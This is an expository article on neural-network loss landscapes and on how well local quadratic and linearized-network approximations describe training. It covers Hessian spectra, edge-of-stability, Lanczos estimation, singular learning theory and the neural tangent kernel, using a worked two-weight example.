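# Neural-network loss landscapes and how far linear approximations of training hold

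## Loss, gradient, curvature and the two linear approximations

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training error as a function of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. It is a surface over a space with one dimension per weight, which means thousands of dimensions for a small network and billions for a large language model. Training starts at a random point on this surface and moves downhill in small steps. For a network of realistic size, nobody can work out in advance where those steps lead, because the slope changes in complicated ways as the weights change.

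Theorists get around this by keeping only the first one or two terms of a Taylor expansion around a chosen point. They then study training on the simplified problem, which they can often solve exactly. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists learning-rate schedules, batch-size scaling and the choice of optimizer among the practical decisions that such theory motivates, at least informally.

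A Taylor expansion is exact at its reference point and accurate near it. How far from that point it stays accurate in a real training run has to be measured, and researchers disagree about the distance. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "linear" for two different approximations. One approximates the gradient as a linear function of the weights, and the other approximates the network's output as a linear function of the weights. They omit different terms, and they can fail at different points in training.

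### Gradient descent

Let θ denote the list of all weights and f(θ) the network's output on a training input. A loss function ℓ(f, y) scores that output against the target y. For numerical targets, the usual choice is squared error, ½(f − y)². For classification and language modelling, it is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over all training examples.

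The gradient g(θ) collects the partial derivatives of L, one for each weight, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η g(θ)

The number η is the learning rate. Computing g over a whole dataset at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. This method is stochastic gradient descent. The estimate equals g on average, but it is noisy because it depends on which examples are drawn. "Full-batch" training, which uses the whole dataset at each step and so avoids this noise, is mostly a research tool.

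An example with two weights, u and v, is small enough to check by hand. The network's output is the product uv, there is one training example, and its target is 1, so

L = ½(uv − 1)²

This is nearly the simplest two-layer network. Its output is the product of the two weights, so it is not linear in them, and its loss is a fourth-degree polynomial. At u = v = 1.5 the output is 2.25, which is 1.25 above the target, and the loss is 0.781. The gradient is (1.25v, 1.25u) = (1.875, 1.875). One step with η = 0.1 reduces both weights to 1.3125 and the loss to 0.261.

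### A gradient that is linear in the weights

The gradient at the new point is no longer 1.875 per weight, and the Hessian H describes how it changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes with the j-th weight. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The loss curves upward along directions with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

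For the two-weight network, the Hessian has v² and u² on the diagonal and 2uv − 1 in both off-diagonal entries. At u = v = 1.5, the diagonal entries are both 2.25 and the off-diagonal entries are both 3.5. The eigenvalues are 5.75, in the direction where both weights increase by the same amount, and −1.25, in the direction where one increases and the other decreases by the same amount.

A real network's Hessian is too large to write out, since a million weights give a matrix with a trillion entries. But as Grosse explains in *Chapter 2* of the notes for a 2021 University of Toronto course, automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by any chosen vector without forming the matrix, in time proportional to one evaluation of the network. This makes curvature measurable in large models.

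If the weights move by δ, the expansion of the gradient to first order is

g(θ + δ) ≈ g + Hδ

Integrating this gives a loss that is quadratic in δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Assuming a linear gradient is therefore equivalent to assuming a quadratic loss, and both give the local quadratic model. In the example, δ is −0.1875 for each weight. The model predicts a new gradient component of 1.875 − 5.75 × 0.1875 = 0.797, and the true value is 0.948.

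How large can that error get? The quadratic model treats H as constant, so the answer depends on how fast H really changes. Suppose that between any two points in the region the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance between them. The exact change in the gradient is the sum of Hδ′ over all the little pieces δ′ of the step, with H taken at each place along the way. A fraction t of the way along, H differs from its starting value by at most tM‖δ‖. Adding up those discrepancies over the whole step gives

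‖g(θ + δ) − g − Hδ‖ ≤ (M/2) ‖δ‖²

and one more integration bounds the error in the loss by (M/6)‖δ‖³. Agafonov, Takáč and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Parameter-Free Second-order Acceleration with Inexact Hessians under Generalized Smoothness*, prove both bounds in this way, in a slightly more general form where M may grow with the size of the gradient. Their paper deals with convex (bowl-shaped) problems, but the argument does not use convexity.

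The bound is close to tight in the example. On the segment that the step crosses, M is 6.36, which allows a gradient error of length 0.224, and the actual error has length 0.214. The next term in the Taylor series, ½∇³L(δ, δ), closely approximates this error, giving 0.158 per weight against a true value of 0.152. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) identify this term in *Self-Stabilization* as what the quadratic model lacks. Because the error scales with the square of the step, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces it about a hundredfold, from 0.152 to 0.0016 per weight.

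The bound is harder to use for a real network. Agafonov and colleagues remark that the constants in such bounds are rarely known, and they study much better-behaved problems than neural networks. The formula shows that a long step or a fast-changing Hessian can cause problems, but not whether either does in a given training run.

### An output that is linear in the weights

The other approximation starts one level further in, at the network. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The linearized network has output

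f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Jδ

and this goes into the original loss function, which stays exactly as it was. The inner products between rows of J for different inputs make up the neural tangent kernel, which governs how such a network learns.

The two approximations are related through a decomposition of the Hessian. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example is Jᵀ times the slope of the loss function, ∂ℓ/∂f. Both factors change when the weights move, so differentiating again gives two terms:

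H = JᵀQJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs and k runs over the outputs. For a whole training set one averages both terms over the examples. The term JᵀQJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It comes from the slope of the loss function changing while the Jacobian stands still. The sum comes from the Jacobian changing, and it carries the weight ∂ℓ/∂f, which is simply the prediction error. With squared error that is f − y. With cross-entropy, if f stands for the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, it is the predicted probability minus the correct one.

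In the two-weight network, J is (v, u) = (1.5, 1.5) and Q is 1, so every entry of G is 2.25 and its eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0. The second-derivative matrix of the output uv has 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Multiplying this matrix by the prediction error of 1.25 gives a matrix with eigenvalues 1.25 and −1.25 in the same two directions. Adding the two matrices' eigenvalues in each direction gives the eigenvalues of H, which are 5.75 and −1.25.

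Linearizing the network sets ∇²f to zero, so G is the Hessian of the linearized network's loss. G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss function is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* gives this as the reason for G's popularity in problems like neural-network training, where H usually has negative eigenvalues. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) credits Nicol Schraudolph's 2002 work with extending G from squared error to any convex loss. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. G can still be used with these networks because it needs only their first derivatives.

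G is a good stand-in for H when the error-weighted term is small. This term vanishes if the network predicts perfectly, and for squared error *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) adds that it is small when the errors are small. H and G are equal at u = v = 1, where the two-weight network hits its target. Grosse points out that for the term to vanish, the loss on each example must be at its own minimum with respect to the outputs, which is a stricter condition than reaching the minimum of the training loss. A network too small to fit its training set never meets this condition. A language model reading new text presumably doesn't either, because the next word is seldom certain, so for such models the size of the error-weighted term needs checking.

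The local quadratic model fixes the whole Hessian, including the error-weighted term, at its starting value. The linearized network drops the error-weighted term but keeps every derivative of the loss function. With cross-entropy, the linearized network's loss is not quadratic, because cross-entropy flattens out as the network becomes confident of the right answer, whereas a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere.

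Theorists also combine the two approximations. Meterez and colleagues compare a linearized network that keeps its cross-entropy loss with a quadratic loss built on G. They chose G over H to make the quadratic convex. A quadratic with a negative eigenvalue has no lower bound in that direction, and an optimizer run on it for long enough will diverge along it. As a result, "the quadratic model" in their paper omits more than a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss would.

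With squared error, a linearized network and a quadratic built on G are identical, but a quadratic built on H still differs from one built on G. The table gives the state of the two-weight network after one step from u = v = 1.5.

| After one step | True value | Quadratic model with H | Linearized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient component, η = 0.1 | 0.948 | 0.797 | 1.031 |
| Loss, η = 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.280 | 0.236 |
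| Gradient component, η = 0.01 | 1.7688 | 1.7672 | 1.7906 |
| Loss, η = 0.01 | 0.71294 | 0.71296 | 0.71252 |

At the larger step, η = 0.1, the linearized network approximates the gradient better than the quadratic model does, but the loss worse. At the smaller step, the quadratic model is much more accurate on both. Its gradient error falls about a hundredfold and its loss error almost a thousandfold, as the two bounds require, while the linearized network's gradient error falls only from 0.083 to 0.022. The linearized network's curvature is off by 1.25 from the start. Its accuracy at η = 0.1 was partly luck, because the curvature error and the neglected change in the Jacobian had opposite signs and partly cancelled. For the same reason, a single match between an approximation and a real training run deserves some suspicion.

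The two approximations differ more along the direction of negative curvature. Suppose u and v start slightly unequal. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference u − v by exactly 1 + ηr, where r is the current prediction error uv − 1. With η = 0.1 and r = 1.25, the difference grows by 12.5% on the first step. The quadratic model matches that step but keeps the growth rate at 12.5% on every later step, whereas the actual rate falls to zero as the error does. In the linearized network the difference never changes, because the eigenvalue of G in that direction is zero.

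### The stability threshold and the descent lemma

The main thing theorists take from the quadratic model is a speed limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, derive it from a loss with a single weight x, ½ax² + bx + c with a > 0. Its minimum is at x* = −b/a, and its gradient ax + b is the same as a(x − x*). A step of gradient descent therefore gives

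x_new − x* = (1 − ηa)(x − x*)

and after t steps the starting distance from the minimum has shrunk or grown by a factor (1 − ηa)ᵗ. If ηa is below 1, x glides in from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots the minimum on every step but still closes in. Above 2 the factor is below −1, and x jumps from side to side in ever wider swings. The condition for convergence is a < 2/η.

With many weights, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes the run diverge. Their example has eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the limit 2/η is 22.2. Each step multiplies the distance along the steep direction by −0.8 and along the flat one by 0.91, so both distances shrink toward zero. At η = 0.11, the limit is 18.2, the factor in the steep direction becomes −1.2, and the run diverges even though the flat direction is still converging. Gradient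 descent on a convex quadratic is therefore stable when the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is below 2/η. The steepest direction caps the learning rate for all directions, which slows convergence along the flat ones.

A negative eigenvalue makes the factor 1 − ηa larger than 1 for any learning rate, so the quadratic model diverges in that direction. Grosse treats this as mostly harmless because the weights move away from the reference point until the expansion is no longer accurate, and by then the true loss has probably begun to curve upward again.

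The threshold for η also depends on u and v. At u = v = 1.5, the sharpness is 5.75 and the threshold is 0.348. At the minimum u = v = 1, the sharpness is 2 and any η below 1 is stable. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the target equally well, but these minima have different thresholds. At u = 2, v = ½, for example, the sharpness is 4.25 and the threshold is 0.47.

Most large networks train with an adaptive optimizer, which gives each weight its own step size. The best known is *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014). It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and, for each weight, a running average ν of recent squared gradients. It moves the weight by −ηm/(√ν + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights whose gradients have been small therefore take larger steps than they would under plain gradient descent. Stability then depends on the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned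 Hessian, which is H with each row divided by the same √ν + ε. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, show that if ν stayed fixed, the limit on this eigenvalue would be (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), where β₁ sets how slowly old gradients fade from m. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η. In practice ν changes during training, so Adam does not follow a linear rule even on an exact quadratic, and the formula is another approximation that needs testing. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW, a close variant of Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese laboratory's report on its own models, describes training most of the network with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole, and keeping AdamW for parts such as the embeddings and the output layer.

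The number 2/η also turns up in a guarantee that needs no quadratic. If the sharpness is at most S all along a step of gradient descent, then the loss lies below a parabola with curvature S, and

L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηS/2) ‖g‖²

This is the descent lemma. When η is below 2/S, the bracket is positive and the loss must fall. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/S, which is why Damian and colleagues describe 1/S as a popular rule for setting the learning rate. Textbooks usually assume the sharpness bound holds everywhere, but the proofs generally need it only near the path that training takes, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. In the two-weight example, with S = 5.75 and η = 0.1, the lemma guarantees a drop in loss of at least 0.501, and the actual drop is 0.520.

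The lemma gives no guarantee for learning rates above 2/S. On a quadratic, gradient descent diverges at those rates. The two-weight network's loss is not quadratic, and it can fall even when η = 0.4, above the limit of 0.348. The quadratic model predicts that the loss will rise from 0.78 to 1.20, but both weights land on 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.096. Real networks can behave similarly for thousands of steps. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent typically runs with the sharpness at or just above 2/η, a regime they named the edge of stability, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over the long run.

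## What the curvature of trained networks looks like

The stability threshold depends on the sharpness, which is one of the Hessian's millions or billions of eigenvalues. Under the local quadratic model, the loss shrinks at its own rate along each eigenvector, so the course of training depends on the full list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum. Levent Sagun and colleagues computed exact spectra for very small networks in 2016 and 2017. For larger networks, researchers estimate the spectrum from Hessian-vector products.

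### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

The usual method is stochastic Lanczos quadrature. It starts with a random vector q₁ of length 1 and multiplies it by H. The product has a part along q₁, of size α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, and a remainder perpendicular to q₁, of length β₁. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives the next vector, q₂. The method then multiplies q₂ by H, subtracts the parts along q₁ and q₂, rescales the remainder to get q₃, and continues in the same way. After m products, the m values of α form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix, and the m − 1 values of β fill the entries on either side of the diagonal. This matrix is H restricted to the m directions q₁ to qₘ, and its eigenvalues are easy to compute.

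These m eigenvalues, called Ritz values, each represent a group of eigenvalues of H. A Ritz value's weight is the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector of the small matrix, which measures how much of the starting vector lies along that group's eigenvectors. A random starting vector has, on average, an equal share along every eigenvector of H, so a Ritz value with a weight of 0.01 represents about 1% of H's eigenvalues. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, explain that a few random starts are enough if their estimates agree closely.

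At u = v = 1.5, the Hessian of the two-weight network has eigenvalues 5.75 and −1.25. Starting from the vector (1, 0), one Hessian-vector product gives a single Ritz value of 2.25, the mean of the two eigenvalues. A second product gives both eigenvalues exactly, each with a weight of ½.

When there are millions of eigenvalues, the method finds the extreme ones first and the small ones last. Meterez and colleagues give the rule of thumb that m products resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten products cover a factor of 100 and the 1,200 they used cover a factor of 1.4 million. In long runs, rounding errors gradually stop the vectors from being perpendicular, and the method starts to find the same eigenvalues again. In their runs, the basic method lost accuracy after about 100 products at any numerical precision. To prevent this, they stored all 1,200 vectors, which took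 about 750 gigabytes for each spectrum, and at each step subtracted the new vector's overlaps with every earlier one. On artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, the estimates were accurate far into the tail.

For models so large that their weights sit on many processors, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, approximate the Hessian-vector product itself by a difference of two gradients:

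Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

This finite-difference method needs only ordinary gradient evaluations, but the result depends on the step size ε. If ε is too small, rounding error obscures the difference between the two gradients, and if it is too large, the gradient is no longer close to linear between the two points. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, large isolated eigenvalues appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the estimated spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no isolated eigenvalues.

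### A few steep directions in classifiers

Sagun and colleagues found that in networks trained to classify, most eigenvalues form a bulk near zero and a few positive outliers are much larger, as Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer summarize in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). There are about as many outliers as classes, so a network that classifies handwritten digits has about ten. Ghorbani and colleagues, and Vardan Papyan in a series of papers from 2018 to 2020, then used Lanczos quadrature to find the same split in larger image networks.

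Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024) offer an explanation for the link between the number of outliers and the number of classes in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*. They attribute the outliers to the Gauss-Newton matrix and the bulk to the error-weighted term, building on Fort and Ganguli's finding that the gradient of a given class's score points in much the same direction for every training example. If the directions were identical, the Jacobian would have the same K rows for every example, where K is the number of classes, and the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀQJ could have at most K nonzero eigenvalues. With cross-entropy the limit would be K − 1, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gur-Ari and colleagues saw a break at nine rather than ten when they measured how stable the top directions were during training, though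 they could not distinguish between the two from the spectra alone.

This account also implies that the outliers should disappear as the predicted probabilities all approach 0 or 1, because Q then approaches zero. Vysogorets and colleagues saw this when they scaled up the initial weights enough to push all the probabilities close to those values. The Gauss-Newton matrix vanished, and only the bulk remained.

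### Where the gradient points and where the loss falls

Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient lies in the outlier directions, using the share of its squared length in the span of the top ten eigenvectors. They tracked this share throughout training for a fully connected network on the MNIST digits, and for a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The share was small at first and rose close to 1 early in training. The span of the top ten eigenvectors changed little after about 100 steps, while the span of the next ten kept drifting.

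For a wider range of settings they used a measure that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which is close to 1 when g lies in the top directions. It was 0.96 for a digit classifier with a smooth activation, 0.89 for a convolutional network trained with Adam, and 0.86 for networks trained on random labels. To first order, a step along −g changes the loss by −η‖g‖², so they inferred that if nearly all of g lies in ten directions, a step confined to those ten should reduce the loss nearly as much. Learning might then take place in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

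Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained small classifiers with ordinary minibatch steps until a running average of the gradient's alignment with the directions of highest curvature passed 0.95. They then kept only the part of each step that lay in those directions, which they recomputed every time. The loss stopped falling, and over a long run it rose slowly. When they instead removed that part and kept only the small remainder, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. The networks still had more to learn when the switch was made, since training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for a transformer classifying sentences.

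The alignment came from minibatch noise. When Song and colleagues switched a run from minibatches to the full dataset, the share of the gradient in the top directions dropped almost immediately from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and it rose again when they switched back. Yet the two kinds of training followed nearly the same path through weight space.

Their toy model shows how both can be true. The loss is L = ½(1000x² + y²), and minibatch noise randomly adds or subtracts 100xy. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along the steep x-axis, but y accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175. With η = 10⁻⁴, each step shrinks x by 10%, while the noise moves it by 0.005 in either direction. x therefore keeps fluctuating around 0.01 and the gradient stays large, but steps confined to x do not change y.

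This experiment undermines the shortcut of taking the average first-order effect of one step and assuming that the gains add up over many steps, since noise undoes the gains along the steep directions. It is not evidence against the more refined local quadratic model, because the toy loss is exactly quadratic.

Later experiments support this. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the part of each step outside the top directions changed the speed of training markedly, while rescaling the part inside them had little effect. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) repeats the projection test with the same result, but also reports that training from the start without the top directions often diverges early at larger learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives how small the learning rate must be for each kind of projected step to lower the expected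 loss, and finds that which kind allows a larger learning rate depends on how strongly the gradient is aligned with the top directions. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* describes a different role for the top directions, in which fluctuations along them reduce the sharpness.

The result may also explain part of the advantage of adaptive optimizers. Song and colleagues compared each optimizer's step with the gradient to calculate its effective learning rate inside and outside the top directions, over the first 1,000 steps of training the transformer. Plain gradient descent had an effective learning rate of 0.01 in both. Adam, at a nominal rate of 0.001, averaged 0.0004 inside and 2.66 outside.

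### Language models

A language model classifies too, with one class for each token in its vocabulary, so its Hessian ought to have thousands of outliers. Meterez and colleagues tested a transformer with 150 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, after training it on 3 billion tokens of web text. They computed each Hessian-vector product over 10 million tokens and found no significant difference when they used 100 million.

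For models trained with batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum had a distinct head that ended near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors in the head lay largely in the unembedding, the final layer, which scores each token. With batches of 1,024 sequences, the spectrum no longer had a distinct head. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam's per-weight step sizes, which can cancel the unembedding's extra curvature when there is little minibatch noise.

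Beyond the head, the spectrum has a long tail that follows a power law, with the i-th largest eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^−α. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) had already reported power-law spectra in both image networks and language models in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*. Meterez and colleagues estimate α at about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. A tenfold increase in i therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 9 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 4.5 for the Hessian. Meterez and colleagues found that the exponents hardly depended on the batch size or on whether Adam's rescaling was included, and that the spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training.

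The Hessian's exponent is the less certain of the two because some of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. Lanczos has to find the extremes of both signs before it can resolve the values in between, which widens the error bands. Even so, without Adam's rescaling, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix agreed in the head of the spectrum at every batch size and differed mainly in the tail. This fits the account from image classifiers, in which the error-weighted term contributes to the bulk and not to the outliers.

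When the exponent is close to 1, there is no natural cutoff between steep and flat directions. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, directions ranked from 100,000 to 1 million have about one-ninth the curvature of those ranked from 10,000 to 100,000, but there are ten times as many of them, so the two groups contribute about equally to the total curvature.

To test whether these flat directions matter for the loss, Meterez and colleagues also started Lanczos from the gradient instead of a random vector, so that its weights measured how the gradient was distributed over the spectrum. On a convex quadratic, moving to the minimum along eigenvector i lowers the loss by gᵢ²/(2λᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient's component along it and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. For the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix at the end of training, with eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, this quantity fell off only as i to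 the power −0.1 to −0.2, whereas scaling theories built on power-law spectra commonly assume a power below −1. Each tenfold range of i therefore accounts for six to eight times as much of the remaining loss as the range before it. Under the quadratic model, most of the loss reduction still available to the language model lay along very flat directions, as in the small classifiers of Song and colleagues.

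Measurements on larger models are much coarser. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) released software that splits Hessian-vector products across several processors in one machine. Granziol and Juarev report that it has produced spectra for models with 10 to 70 billion parameters. Their own method works across machines, and they applied it to OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, using ten Lanczos steps and sequences of 64 tokens. By the 1/m² rule, ten steps resolve eigenvalues within a factor of 100 of the largest, which is enough to show outliers but not a power-law tail. It is unknown whether the exponents from the 150-million-parameter model hold at that size.

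Curvature also varies from one part of a network to another. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the curvature spectrum differs dramatically between a transformer's parameter blocks. They argue that this is why plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses a single learning rate for every block, trains transformers so much worse than Adam. On problems without such differences, the two optimizers could perform equally well.

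Meterez and colleagues, by contrast, found that the tail was spread across layer types in proportion to their parameter counts. These results need not conflict, because Meterez and colleagues included a separate scaling factor for each layer type in their matrices. Also, each Ritz vector deep in the tail represents a large group of eigenvectors, which may individually be much less evenly spread.

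Many methods for optimizing or compressing networks treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, with zeros wherever a row belongs to one layer and a column to another. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and compared the part of the result in each layer with what that layer's own block would give. The relative error was 0.94, and the cosine between the two was 0.31. Squaring the cosine suggests that a layer's own block holds about a tenth of the squared entries in its rows, against 1/28 if they were spread evenly. Curvature is stronger within a layer than between any two layers, but the 27 cross-layer blocks together far outweigh the layer's own block.

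They report an even worse result for a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model under fine-tuning, with a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine near zero. This result is harder to trust. With a random vector, the within-layer and cross-layer contributions are independent, so dropping one should not on average cause an error larger than the full product. The products in this experiment were also very small, about 0.004 in length, so rounding error may account for a good part of them.

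### Near-zero eigenvalues and degenerate minima

Some flat directions have exactly zero curvature. In the two-weight network, every pair with uv = 1 fits the target, so the Hessian at each of these minima has a zero eigenvalue along the curve they form. Small datasets produce many more zero eigenvalues. With n training examples and K outputs, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most nK nonzero eigenvalues, so a network with a million weights that perfectly fits 5,000 images in ten classes has at least 950,000 directions with no curvature. For a language model, the number of training tokens times the vocabulary size far exceeds the number of weights, so this bound does not guarantee any zero eigenvalues.

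Gradient descent still makes progress along a direction with a small positive eigenvalue, but slowly. With the learning rate at the stability limit, it takes about 350,000 steps to halve the distance to the minimum along a direction a million times flatter than the steepest one.

If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the quadratic term doesn't show how the loss changes in that direction. For example, L = w⁴ has second derivative 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so the local quadratic model there is zero everywhere. The true loss is 0.0001 at w = 0.1 and 1 at w = 1. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − 4ηw² at each step, and this factor approaches 1 as w shrinks. After a large number of steps t, w is close to 1/√(8ηt), which shrinks much more slowly than the exponential decay on a quadratic with positive curvature.

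Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes such minima by volume instead of curvature. It measures the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For L = w² these settings fill an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), and for L = w⁴ they fill one of width 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001 the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. In general the volume shrinks as a power of ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and the exponent is called the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴, and d/2 for a minimum with d weights and positive curvature in every direction. A lower coefficient means that more of the surrounding weight settings have a loss close to the minimum.

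Watanabe, Daniel Murfet, Edmund Lau and colleagues argue that degenerate minima are the normal case in neural networks, and that a Hessian cannot describe them. They start from Bayesian statistics, where the probability given to a region around a minimum depends on its volume as well as its fit. The textbook approximation to that volume divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, so it fails at a degenerate minimum, where the determinant is zero. Watanabe's theory gives a formula that still works there. For n examples, a region's free energy is approximately nL plus the local learning coefficient times log n, where L is the average loss per example at the minimum, and regions with lower free energy get more of the probability. A highly degenerate minimum can therefore get more probability than one that fits the data slightly better, and which of the two gets more may change as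 n grows.

Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues narrows the possible values of the coefficient but doesn't determine it. The functions w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but their coefficients are ¼ and ⅙. If r of the d eigenvalues at a minimum are positive and the rest are zero, each curved direction contributes ½ to the coefficient. Each of the other directions contributes, on average, between 0 (if the loss is constant along it) and ¼ (if the loss rises as a fourth power). With a million weights and ten positive eigenvalues, the coefficient could be anywhere from 5 to about 250,000.

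Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They run a random walk from the trained weights in which the chance of visiting a point is proportional to exp(−sL), with a penalty that keeps the walk close to the start. Here s is usually n/log n. The estimate is s times the average rise in loss over the walk. If the penalty is weak enough to ignore, this gives ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. They checked the method on networks without nonlinear activations, for which the correct value is known from theory, with up to 100 million parameters.

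There is no such answer to check against for ordinary networks, and the estimate depends on the walk's step size, its length and the strength of the penalty. The formula also assumes that the walk starts at a local minimum. Training usually stops short of one, and if the walk then finds lower losses, the estimate can be negative.

A deeper objection is that, at a finite s, the estimate can differ from the exact coefficient. Adding a little curvature to the fourth-power example gives L = w⁴ + 0.01w², whose exact coefficient is ½ because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But beyond |w| = 0.1, where the loss is only 0.0002, the fourth power is larger. A walk that typically climbs well above that loss gives an estimate near ¼, while one that stays well below it gives ½. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that, in almost every case of interest, the estimator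 similarly measures the size of the basin at a chosen tolerance for loss, which tends to be larger for models that generalize well, and mostly does not measure the geometry of a singularity. Likewise, a tiny positive eigenvalue in the tail of a language model's spectrum describes the loss only while the weights stay close to the point of measurement.

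## The view that wide networks train as linear models

For very wide networks, there are proofs that a local expansion stays accurate over a whole training run, which nobody can guarantee in advance for most networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler's *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that as a network's hidden layers grow toward infinite width, its training approaches that of a linearized network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues' *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) bounded the remaining gap at large finite widths. It also compared real networks with their linearizations and suggested that many realistic networks may already train this way, in which case much of the theory of training reduces to linear algebra.

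### The neural tangent kernel

Let f now stand for the list of outputs on all the training inputs, with one output per input, and let r = f − y be the list of errors. Take the loss to be half the sum of the squared errors. (Using the sum instead of the average only changes the scale of the learning rate.) The gradient is Jᵀr, so one step of gradient descent moves the weights by δ = −ηJᵀr. The outputs of a linearized network then change by Jδ = −ηJJᵀr. The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and the errors follow

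r ← (I − ηK) r

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of K belongs to a pair of inputs. It is large if changing the weights to raise the output on one input also raises it on the other.

In a linearized network J never changes, so K doesn't either. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ is therefore multiplied by the same factor, 1 − ηλ, at every step. For a small learning rate, the share left after t steps is about e^(−ηλt).

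Suppose two training inputs resemble each other, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.9, for an error that both inputs share, and 0.1, for errors of opposite sign. With η = 0.5, the shared error shrinks twentyfold at every step, while the opposite errors shrink by only 5% and take 45 steps to fall tenfold. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason for early stopping, since a run that ends early has fitted the patterns with large eigenvalues but mostly not the others.

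K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is JᵀJ for this loss. The largest eigenvalue of K is therefore the sharpness of the linearized network, and the 2/η limit applies to it. In the two-weight network, K is the single number u² + v², which is 4.5 at u = v = 1.5.

The same reasoning predicts the output on a new input x. Let k(x) be the row of kernel values between x and each training input. Every step changes the output on x by −ηk(x)r, and adding up the steps gives

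f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(y − f₀)

at the end of training, where f₀ denotes outputs at the start. Apart from the starting outputs, this is kernel regression, an older method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Anyone who knows the starting outputs and their gradients can therefore write down the trained linearized network without training it.

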